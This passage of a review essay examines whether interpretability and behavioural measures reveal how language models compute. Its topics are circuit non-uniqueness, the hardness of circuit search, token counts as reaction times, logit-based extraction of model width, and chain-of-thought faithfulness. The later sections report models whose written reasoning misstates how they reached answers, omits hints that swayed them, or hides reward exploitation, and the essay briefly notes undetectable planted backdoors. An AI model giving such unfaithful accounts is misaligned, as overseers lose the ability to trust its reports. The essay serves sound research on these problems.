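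Méloux and colleagues, however, found that different algorithms could each match the same network perfectly, which is a more serious problem than duplicated units or inverted labels. Their result concerns the kinds of mappings researchers already use, whereas a later theorem shows that almost any algorithm can match almost any network if the mapping is flexible enough.

### What the replies settle

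Stricter criteria would remove some of the rivals. In the example, a researcher might claim that P alone holds the network's answer to "is at least one input 1?" To test this, the researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but replaces P with its value for (0, 0), which is 0. If the claim is right, the answer should change from 1 to 0. But P′ still contributes 0.5 to the score, so the answer remains 1 and the claim fails. The answer changes only if the researcher replaces P and P′ together. A circuit can therefore reproduce the network's outputs and still fail this interchange test. Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework by Martina Vilas and colleagues that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests, but they don't claim that any existing set of criteria leaves exactly one explanation.

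Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this possibility seriously. The reply works well for the inverted labels, which never lead to different predictions, but less well for circuits. Anyone who believed that P and Q were the whole mechanism would expect the network to fail without P, when P′ would take over. An engineer who wanted to disable a dangerous ability by deleting its circuit could make the same mistake. But someone with full access can tell such rival explanations apart by deleting P and seeing whether the network fails, a kind of test that was never possible for Anderson's rival theories of mental images.

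Toy networks may also exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a hidden unit can be on or off in at most 16 different patterns, and a label that fits is easy to find. The network that added numbers modulo 113 had 12,769 possible inputs. An interpretation is much less likely to fit all of those by accident, particularly one as specific as five frequencies with matching cosines and sines. But a richer task doesn't guarantee agreement, since two teams with all the weights of a similar network disagreed about whether it used the Clock or the Pizza.

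Méloux and colleagues also found that networks had fewer valid explanations when trained on several logical functions at once, up to four. Presumably, a circuit or label that happens to suit one function often fails on another. Large language models learn an enormous number of tasks, so they might leave much less room for rival explanations than an XOR network does. But they are also vastly larger, and in the experiments larger networks had more valid explanations. An experiment with four functions doesn't show which effect is stronger in a model with billions of weights.

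### Many circuits in language models

Researchers have since looked for the same problem in real language models, where they can't check every possible explanation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire had asked a model with 32 billion weights a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer was Scar, the villain. When it removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered Simba, the hero. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. To find out how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, Yavuz studied groups of 12 in smaller models, because a computer can test all 4,096 subsets of a group that size.

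In the main experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, Simba in this example. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

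The full group was rarely needed. Between one and eight neurons were enough, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, Yavuz found two groups that had no neurons in common and could each change the preference without the other. Such pairs were found in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been relatively unsure of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results, so the comparison needs repeating on new questions. The pattern is plausible, though, because more groups of neurons should be able to change a preference when the model is already close to switching.

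These results show that no single group of neurons was responsible, but they don't show that the models could be using several algorithms. A model might work out "Simba" by one method and store the result in many neurons, much as the XOR network stores the same number in P and P′. Changing any of several separate groups could then change the answer. Part of the effect may not involve Simba, because copying the neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question also made the right answer less likely.

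Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how ablation can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right option by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This result meets the usual standard for saying that neurons matter for knowing capitals. But the 12 neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model evidently needed them to be on, much as all three games needed many of the same transistors, but there was no sign that they held information about particular capitals.

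Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits mean different computations. They studied five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights on a copying task. Given A B C D and later A B C, the model should continue with D. The team sorted tokens by how often they occur in the training data, then ran an automated method, ACDC, on common tokens, rare tokens and groups in between. ACDC removes connections when doing so barely changes the output, and returns the rest as the circuit. Across five models, five sets of tokens and three runs on each set, ACDC returned 75 circuits.

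Connections found with one set of tokens also helped with the others, although the circuits looked specialized, with different connections for different sets and larger circuits for rare tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The team could also swap internal states between runs on common and rare tokens without disrupting the copying. Even repeated runs on tokens of the same frequency gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC finds one of many equivalent sets of connections, and that small differences in the input can determine which one.

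To check that its tests could detect a difference, the team trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. The same analysis found two different computations in the six networks where separate ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components. The main result still covers a very simple task, and the team did not look for specialization at particular token positions or within a component. But it suggests that a language model might be using far fewer algorithms than it has circuits.

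This helps people who want to know the algorithm more than those who want to locate it. Chen and colleagues (2026), whose work Yavuz discusses, also found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including one with very few connections, none of them indispensable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits overlap heavily because they contain largely the same MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process a token's vector after attention has mixed in information from other tokens. An accurate list of components can therefore still reveal little about what is special to the behavior.

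The choice of method adds uncertainty. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites later work by Méloux's group showing that one popular method returns markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts, and proposes circuits with stability guarantees. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the argument that explanations need not be unique. It argues that an explanation submitted as evidence about a system does not survive equally defensible changes to the analysis. It also mentions a case where two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior and a third judged both partly correct. Stable circuits would make such disputes less common, but a method that returns the same circuit every time can still leave open what that circuit computes.

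### When the search takes too long

Even if a network had exactly one good explanation, finding it might take too much computing time. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how this computing time grows with the network's size, assuming that the investigator has the entire network. Their proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of layers of simple units. Transformers contain such networks, so the results also bear on searches for circuits of individual neurons in language models.

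Running a small circuit quickly shows whether it gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input, but finding such a circuit can take far longer. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.7 × 10²³ groups of ten or fewer neurons, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than eight million years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this search problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

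Requiring the circuit to be small or the network to be shallow does not remove the difficulty. Trying every group of ten neurons takes a number of steps that grows roughly as the tenth power of the network's size, so a network ten times as large takes about ten billion times as long. Adolfi and colleagues show that there is unlikely to be a method whose running time depends heavily on the size of the circuit but only mildly on the size of the network. Unless widely held assumptions about computation are wrong, an efficient method also cannot guarantee a circuit close to the smallest one.

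The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every input. Even checking a proposed circuit may then be infeasible, because a network that takes 100 binary values has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs to compare. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference in difficulty to help explain why a circuit can look faithful on the researchers' examples and then fail on others.

Their results also show that counting all the circuits that match a network, as Méloux and colleagues did, is intractable in general. We could instead look for what the rival circuits have in common. In the XOR network, for instance, Q belongs to all three perfect circuits, so we could be sure that it matters whichever circuit we preferred. But finding a small set of neurons that every successful circuit needs is also NP-hard.

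Some less ambitious searches are fast. One such search removes neurons one by one until the output changes, then puts the last one back. If the network has 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs, provided the output changes at some point. The result is a circuit that works and includes one neuron it needs. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit "quasi-minimal", because any number of its other neurons may be unnecessary. They argue that ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this kind, which would explain why its results are often useful but vary so much, since removing the neurons in a different order can leave a different circuit.

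Researchers can also check whether a behavior survives every possible deletion within a small set of neurons. Yavuz could run exhaustive experiments because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets. A hundred neurons have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, and the researcher would also have to know which hundred to choose.

These worst-case results apply to the hardest networks anyone could construct, and trained networks may be easier. Nanda's team found a detailed algorithm in one, although it was small and they knew which function it computed. People also solve many NP-complete problems in practice, for example when they plan deliveries or verify computer chips. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful internal structure, but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. That judgment seems a little strong, because failures of today's search methods could be due to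 poor methods as well as hard networks.

The obstacle also applies to the study of brains. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already argued in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that scientists trying to understand a mind from its physical parts would still face computational hardness, even if they overcame the other obstacles. A neuroscientist with a perfect recording of a brain could therefore have all the relevant information but no feasible way to extract an explanation from it.

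Someone may also make the search hard on purpose. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a network can contain planted behavior that nobody with realistic computing power could detect, even with access to all its weights. Ordinary training isn't designed to do this, so an investigator's chances of success depend partly on whether anyone who built the network wanted to hide something.

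## Whether token probabilities and token counts work like reaction times

Sternberg could draw conclusions about human memory from response times because people took longer when they had more digits to search. Response times are much less informative about a language model that answers without first writing out its reasoning. Every forward pass goes through the same layers, whether the next word is obvious or depends on solving a puzzle. Passes slow down as the text grows or when the server is busy, but neither delay depends on how hard the problem is.

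*Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* reports that GPT-4o took a median of 0.2 seconds to answer multiple-choice questions about oral surgery, whether its answer was right or wrong. OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it answers, took 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that a model's response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens it produces, so o3 presumably wrote more before its wrong answers. Response time therefore adds little information once we know the number of tokens.

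### Substitutes for clock time

One substitute is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to a model. It equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a probability of 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 1/8 gives 3.

Researchers also count the tokens in a model's chain of thought, which measures computation more directly because 600 tokens take twice as many passes through the model as 300. Most closed models hide their raw reasoning, so Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* estimates its length from the number of tokens billed. These counts can be coarse. OpenAI's o3-mini uses reasoning tokens in multiples of 64, according to *Think Fast* (2026), so a difference of ten tokens may not show up.

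The last substitute for reaction time is the layer at which a prediction settles. To find it, a researcher applies the model's final step directly to each layer's vector, skipping the remaining layers. This technique, the logit lens, gives probabilities for the next word at every layer. The tuned lens does the same but first adjusts each vector with a correction trained to bring the result close to the model's final prediction. Researchers can calculate surprisal and count tokens from outputs alone, but both lenses require the weights and activations.

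Studies often confuse predicting how long people take to read a word or solve a problem with revealing which algorithm the model uses. For example, readers may slow down at a word with high surprisal, but the model does no more computation for that word than for any other. A lookup table with the same probabilities as a transformer would predict reading times equally well, even though it uses a different algorithm.

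Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, use the term "linking hypothesis" for the rule that connects a model's measure to a human one, such as "higher surprisal means longer reading". They warn that a model may fit human data closely under one rule but not under another, and that it can fit well on average while failing on the contrasts psychologists designed an experiment to test.

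### Surprisal, layers and reading times

*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) cites studies that found that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages and that, in English, reading time increases linearly with surprisal. Halving a word's probability therefore adds about the same delay whether the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/4 to 1/8. But other studies found that surprisal from larger models, which predict text better, is often a worse predictor of reading times.

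Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, argue that this happens because researchers took surprisal only from the last layer. They applied both lenses to openly available models with up to 66 billion weights and compared every layer's surprisal with 15 sets of human data. For people who pressed a key to reveal a story word by word, surprisal from the second fifth of the layers improved predictions over three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. With surprisal from inner layers, larger models generally predicted the human data at least as well as smaller ones.

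The layer that best predicted people's response times depended on the task. In the Maze task, people choose which of two words continues a sentence. On the same stories, late layers predicted their choice times far better than early ones. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles surprisal based only on the preceding word. They suggest that early layers use less context, as people do when they read quickly.

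The results also depend on the lens. On the Maze data, the last fifth of the layers did about 20 times as well as the first fifth with the logit lens, but only about four times as well with the tuned lens. For one set of brain recordings, the earliest layers did best with the logit lens and the latest did best with the tuned lens. The model never uses the word probabilities that a lens reads from its middle layers, so how human-like a layer appears depends partly on how the researcher reads it.

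Riccio and Maturo looked at individual words instead of choosing one layer for a whole text. They define a word's resolution depth D as the average position in the network at which its surprisal changes, with larger changes counting for more. In a model with four layers, the steps have midpoints at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The table shows two invented words that end with the same surprisal.

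| | Before layer 1 | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early word | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Late word | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0.75 |

For the early word, the changes are 6, 1, 0 and 1, so D is (6 × 0.125 + 1 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.875) / 8 = 0.25.

Across eight English reading datasets, with 81,957 words and ten models, people read late-resolving words more slowly than equally surprising words that resolved early. The effect is tiny. Adding D to a prediction that already used surprisal, word length, frequency and other controls made each reading time about 0.026 percent more probable on average. The gains for the GPT-2 and Pythia models each came from a single dataset, and when Riccio and Maturo treated the datasets as a sample of all possible ones, the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero. But in seven of the eight datasets, D did better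 than a version computed with the layers in random order, and untrained networks showed no gain. The order in which a trained network forms its predictions therefore seems to carry some information about reading, though too little to be useful in practice.

Access to activations can yield predictors that have little to do with surprisal. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) fitted a straight line to GPT-2's internal vectors for the last three words and measured how far the next vector fell from that line. This distance was almost uncorrelated with surprisal (r = 0.044). People took about 0.8 percent longer over unsurprising words that fell far from the line, and about 4 percent longer over surprising words that stayed close to it. In sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", the measure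 helped when the line was fitted to three or seven words but not when it was fitted to five, which makes it hard to say what the model or the readers were tracking.

None of these results identifies the algorithm a model uses to predict words. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) shows why by comparing people with large and small vocabularies who read English as a second language. In 10 of 12 models, the layers that best predicted how long people first looked at a word were slightly deeper for the readers with small vocabularies. The average difference was 2.4 percent of the model's depth, or about one layer in a 48-layer model. Both groups were compared using the same models and texts, so the shift must come from the readers. The best-fitting layer therefore depends on the readers as well as the network.

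### Reasoning tokens and human response times

Token counts look more promising, because a model that reasons in writing does more computation on some problems than on others. Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared token counts with human reaction times in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and puzzles with colored grids. According to MIT News, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

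Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report how closely token counts from DeepSeek-R1, an open model, correlate with human response times. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven tasks. The within-task figure is more informative, because the 0.97 is based on only seven points and the tasks differ in many ways besides the steps needed to solve them. A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times between problems of the same kind.

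Problem length can also produce such a correlation, because people take longer to read a long problem and a model may write more about it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which studies choosing the best explanation for some facts, reports a correlation of 0.67 between an item's length and human response time. Token counts still predicted response times after the researchers removed the effect of length, very clearly for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The match doesn't hold for every task, though. On 50 items with invented words, o4-mini used more tokens where people took longer, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) concludes that its results don't support a general correspondence between token counts and response times.

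In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned, including not at all, on problems from six of the seven tasks. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six. On a set of 12 sums, the model wrote about as many tokens for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to write more about harder problems because their training examples paired such problems with longer solutions.

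If a model answers just as well without writing anything, it doesn't need the written tokens as steps. This is strong evidence against treating its token counts as counts of necessary steps on those five tasks. But it doesn't show that the tokens do nothing when the model writes them, and the correlation with human times still holds. Hu and Wang report that de Varda and colleagues, in their replies, defended the match at the "rational" level rather than the algorithmic one. On that reading, people and models both do more processing on problems that require more, possibly by different methods.

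Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models with the reasoning effort set to low, medium and high. The correlations with human times hardly changed, and they take this as a sign that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens. But the setting hardly changed the token counts either, especially in arithmetic. They say themselves that such a test is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the reasoning, so this result adds little evidence.

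The comparison of different sums is more useful. Problems that are harder for people, such as those with three numbers instead of two or with a carry, took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, though these were 16 comparisons repeated at three nearly identical settings. A carry reliably slowed people when problems were written in digits but not in number words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same difference. Such a detailed match is hard to explain if the model writes a standard amount for each type of problem. But the model could still have learned from worked solutions to write an extra sentence for a carry.

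Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's written reasoning, provides evidence against that explanation. Hu and Wang cite a study in which distilled models still produced long reasoning, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. If copying longer solutions to harder problems were enough to produce the correlation, distillation should have preserved it. But a weaker model may also copy the pattern badly, so this evidence isn't decisive.

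Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that people and five reasoning models all took longer on harder problems. Across attempts at the same problem, though, the models wrote more when they got it wrong, while people spent less time when they got it wrong. Correlations between averages can hide this difference. For example, a model might use 200 tokens on an easy problem when it is right and 300 when it is wrong, and 400 and 600 on a hard one. A person might take 10 seconds when right and 8 when wrong on the easy problem, and 20 and 16 on the hard one. The model's tokens and the person's time both double on the hard problem, so the averages rise together, even though the model uses more tokens when it is wrong and the person takes less time. People may give up where models keep trying, and anyone who claims that both use the same procedure has to explain why errors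 are longer for models and shorter for people.

### What probabilities reveal about the network

Logits can be used to determine a network's width, d, with almost no uncertainty. Width is a fact about the network's implementation: the number of entries in its final internal vector. The model computes the logits by multiplying that vector by a fixed matrix with one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary.

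Suppose that the vocabulary has four tokens and that d = 2. The rows for tokens A, B, C and D are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A token's logit is its first weight times the first number in the vector, plus its second weight times the second. Three inputs might produce these results:

| Final vector | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Logit of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
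| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Someone who saw only the logits would notice that C always equals A + B, and that D always equals 2A − B. The third row of logits is also 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. However many inputs the investigator tried, every new row would be a mixture of the first two. Mathematicians express this by saying that the table has rank 2, and the rank reveals the width. A real model might have 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. After 4,096 independent rows, every further row would be a mixture of earlier ones. (If the final vectors happened to leave some directions unused, the rank would be lower than the width.)

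The argument also works with probabilities. Under softmax, a token's log probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this argument in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to find that OpenAI's models Ada and Babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their interfaces return. Companies with closed models now typically offer probabilities for at most a few top tokens, which are too few to apply the argument directly. With an open model, anyone can look up the width.

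The rank doesn't determine the format of the final vector, as Anderson would have expected. A network could store x + y and x − y where this one stores x and y, and a suitably changed matrix would give exactly the same logits. The width also doesn't show how the network computed the vector. Like Rolnick and Körding's recovery of weights, the inference assumes that we know the type of network.

### What training can change

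Pylyshyn asked which mental operations a person's beliefs can't change. Similarly, we can ask which measures of a language model a developer could change by training it further, while keeping the same architecture.

Training doesn't change a model's width, its number of layers or its single pass per token, but it determines which tokens are probable, so it can change surprisal a great deal. A developer who trained a model to write formally would raise the surprisal of "kids" and lower that of "children", perhaps without affecting how the model identifies who the sentence is about. Training also determines the layer at which a prediction settles. The architecture only sets the number of layers, and the model runs all of them even if its prediction stops changing halfway through. A human response time, by contrast, ends when the person responds.

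Token counts are especially easy to change through training. Suppose a developer rewards a model with 1 point for a right answer and deducts 0.0005 points per token. On one problem, the model is right 90 percent of the time after 300 tokens and 85 percent of the time after 100. Long answers then earn 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 points on average and short ones 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, so training favors the short ones. Without the deduction, it would favor the long ones, even though the problem and the model's chances of solving it with a given number of tokens are the same.

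Training can produce a pattern that looks like a sign of separate stages. The Decoder describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to have additive thinking times, so that a two-part task takes about as long as its two parts combined. Sternberg treated additive times as evidence for separate processes because nobody had trained people to produce them. In a model trained this way, additive token counts may show only that the training worked.

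A change in overall length doesn't by itself make token counts useless as a measure. People also answer faster when an experimenter tells them to hurry, and psychologists still learn from their response times by comparing easy and hard trials under the same instructions. Token counts can be useful in the same way if the differences between problems remain when overall length changes. But additional tokens don't necessarily help. Marjanovic et al., in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found a "sweet spot" beyond which further reasoning can make DeepSeek-R1 perform worse. Shah and colleagues add that some tokens may only reflect the required format, as when a user asks for structured data.

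### Testing whether a measure tracks steps

To show that token counts track steps of computation, an experimenter would have to vary the number of steps while keeping everything else the same. Suppose every prompt lists, in scrambled order, the same number of handovers of a key from one person to another. The question names the first holder and asks who has the key after n handovers. The prompt's length and the form of the answer stay the same whatever n is, but a model that follows the key from person to person needs n steps.

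If the model uses about 20 tokens per step, its token count should rise by about 20 with each additional handover. This linear increase wouldn't be enough to show that the model works through the handovers one at a time, because it might have learned to write more whenever n is larger. The experimenter could therefore stop the reasoning after 60 tokens and ask for the answer. A model that completes one step every 20 tokens should do well up to n = 3 and badly beyond that. The experimenter could also tell the model who held the key after the third handover, and it should then need about 60 fewer tokens. Vankov and colleagues' intervention resembles the first of these tests, but their problems did not have a known number of steps, so they could not predict where accuracy should fall.

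The experimenter could then train the model with a penalty on length. If the model then used five tokens per handover, but its token counts still rose linearly with n and stopping it early still caused errors at the predicted points, the count would still measure the same steps, with fewer tokens for each. If the counts became the same for every n while the answers stayed correct, the model would be doing the work inside its forward passes, which a token count doesn't measure.

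With access to the activations, the experimenter could run a similar test on a model that answers without written reasoning. If the prediction settles in later layers as n grows, that would suggest that the layers work through the handovers in order, but the lens might be misleading. To check, the experimenter could use an interchange intervention, which means looking for the activations that represent the third holder and replacing them with those from a prompt in which somebody else held the key at that point. If the layers do follow the key step by step, the swap should change the answer when it is made before the layers that work out the fourth handover, but not after them.

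## Whether written reasoning reports the computation

When asked for 27 + 38, a model may write in its chain of thought (CoT) that 7 and 8 make 15, that it carries the 1, and that the answer is 65. This seems to show that the model works like the carry program and not like the table. Many researchers read chains of thought this way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used CoT also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

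A model's written reasoning is always an output, which the model writes because training made that text probable. It can also be a report, meaning a description of the steps that led to the answer. And it can be part of the computation, because every token the model writes becomes input for later passes, so a written "carry 1" may affect the next digit. If a student copies an answer and then invents the working, the working is an output, but it is neither a report nor part of how she got the answer. An accountant who jots down subtotals uses them to reach the total, but they don't describe how she added the figures.

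Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it accurately reports the model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms that produced the answer.

### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's accounts of their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior with a plausible theory of why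 anyone would act that way, and that an onlooker could have given the same explanation.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the value of a report depends on what the psychologist asks for and when. People who think aloud while they multiply 24 by 36 can usually report the intermediate products, because these pass through short-term memory. People who are asked afterwards why they did something may guess. Steps that have become automatic with practice leave nothing in short-term memory, so even an honest person thinking aloud will leave them out.

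A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud because it comes before the answer, while a model's explanation of an answer it has already given resembles the shoppers' explanations. The comparison is limited because a model learned to write both kinds of text from examples and rewards. It could have learned what good reasoning looks like without any access to the steps of its own computation.

### How Claude adds

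In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

The team had broken Haiku's activations down into labeled features and traced which of these influenced the answer. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to reach "near 92". The other used only the last digits. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Since numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the estimate only has to be within five of the true sum, and the model doesn't need to carry a digit.

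The answer of 95 fits both the school method and the parallel paths, and only the internal analysis suggested the parallel paths. As far as the team could trace the steps, Haiku's explanation described them incorrectly. It mainly shows that Haiku had learned how people explain addition. The researchers also tested one of the paths by intervening on it. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a journal citation, where Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 (1959 + 36 = 1995). When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if Haiku uses the feature to find the last digit.

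Someone who had thought of the parallel method could also have looked for signs of it in Haiku's outputs. An estimate too low would give 85, and one too high would give 105. Forgetting to carry would also give 85, but not 105. If Haiku gave noticeably more probability to 105 than to other wrong answers, that would count against the school method.

The internal account also has gaps. The method traces how features affect one another but not why attention moves information from one token to another, and the researchers say that it gave no satisfactory explanation in many other cases. We should therefore be more confident that the two paths exist than that Haiku has no carrying step anywhere. Researchers at MIT have a rival account. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, they found that language models represent numbers as points on helices and add them by rotation. A helix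 has a position along its length, which could encode rough size, and an angle, which could encode the last digit, so the two accounts may describe similar computations in different terms. We can't settle this dispute, like the one over the Clock and the Pizza, without deciding how finely to describe the steps.

In the addition case, Haiku gave its explanation after a one-word answer, so the case isn't evidence about reasoning written before an answer. The same team also studied problems where Haiku wrote out an intermediate value and then multiplied it by 5. In one problem, that value was the square root of 0.64. Haiku wrote 0.8, and the team found that it had worked out the square root of 64. In another, the value was the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute directly, and the user claimed to have got a final answer of 4. Haiku again wrote 0.8, but the team traced the figure to the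 user's claim, because 4 divided by 5 is 0.8.

The two texts contain the same number in the same place, and reading them would not show that Haiku calculated it in one case and worked backwards in the other. An outsider could still have found this out by changing the user's claim. When the researchers did so, the written cosine changed to match, while the written square root stayed the same. Haiku also used the false 0.8 in its later computation, multiplying it by 5. So a later step can depend on a written step even when the text misrepresents how the model produced that step.

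### The hint experiments

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that changed its answer. They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to one option. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. A model that switched on 40 questions and mentioned the hint on ten of them would have a mention rate of 25 percent.

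There were six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's formatting, and an answer supposedly obtained by breaking into a database. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a further experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

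Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

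How often models are found to acknowledge a hint depends greatly on what counts as acknowledgment. Young had one model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched the reasoning for keywords such as "professor", and sent only the texts without them to a panel of three other models. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgment when a model had switched to the suggested answer.

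| Hint | Switched answers | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the formatting | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the reasoning about the professor's hint passed under the second method, but only about half of it counted as relying on the professor's opinion. A model might mention what the professor believes and then give other reasons for choosing the same option. A reader would then know that the hint was there, but not that it had changed the answer.

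Some of the switches may also have been accidental, because adding any text to a prompt can change a close decision, and Young's count includes every switch to the suggested option. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs. If 2 percent of these, about 120, switched by accident and never mentioned the hint, excluding them would raise Sonnet 4's lowest rate from 36 to 44 percent and its highest from 79 to 82 percent. Accidents could therefore explain some of the gap between the hints, but not most of it.

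Young also used a rough word search to compare the reasoning with the final answer shown to users. The search found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the answers. Young describes this as suppression, but the instructions asked the model only to pick an option, which normally gives no reason to explain what influenced the choice. Still, the finding is a good reason for people who want to know about such influences to read the reasoning.

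*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these experiments treat omitting a hint as proof of unfaithfulness. A forward pass combines a huge number of influences, and any readable summary must omit most of them. The objection is correct that the steps in the text may be genuine even if the hint is missing. It is less convincing about the hint itself, because readers need to know about an influence that changes the answer. If the summary omits the hint, they would expect the same answer without it.

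The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found models that gave the same yes-or-no answer to contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason did this less often, but still did it sometimes.

### When the model cannot do without the text

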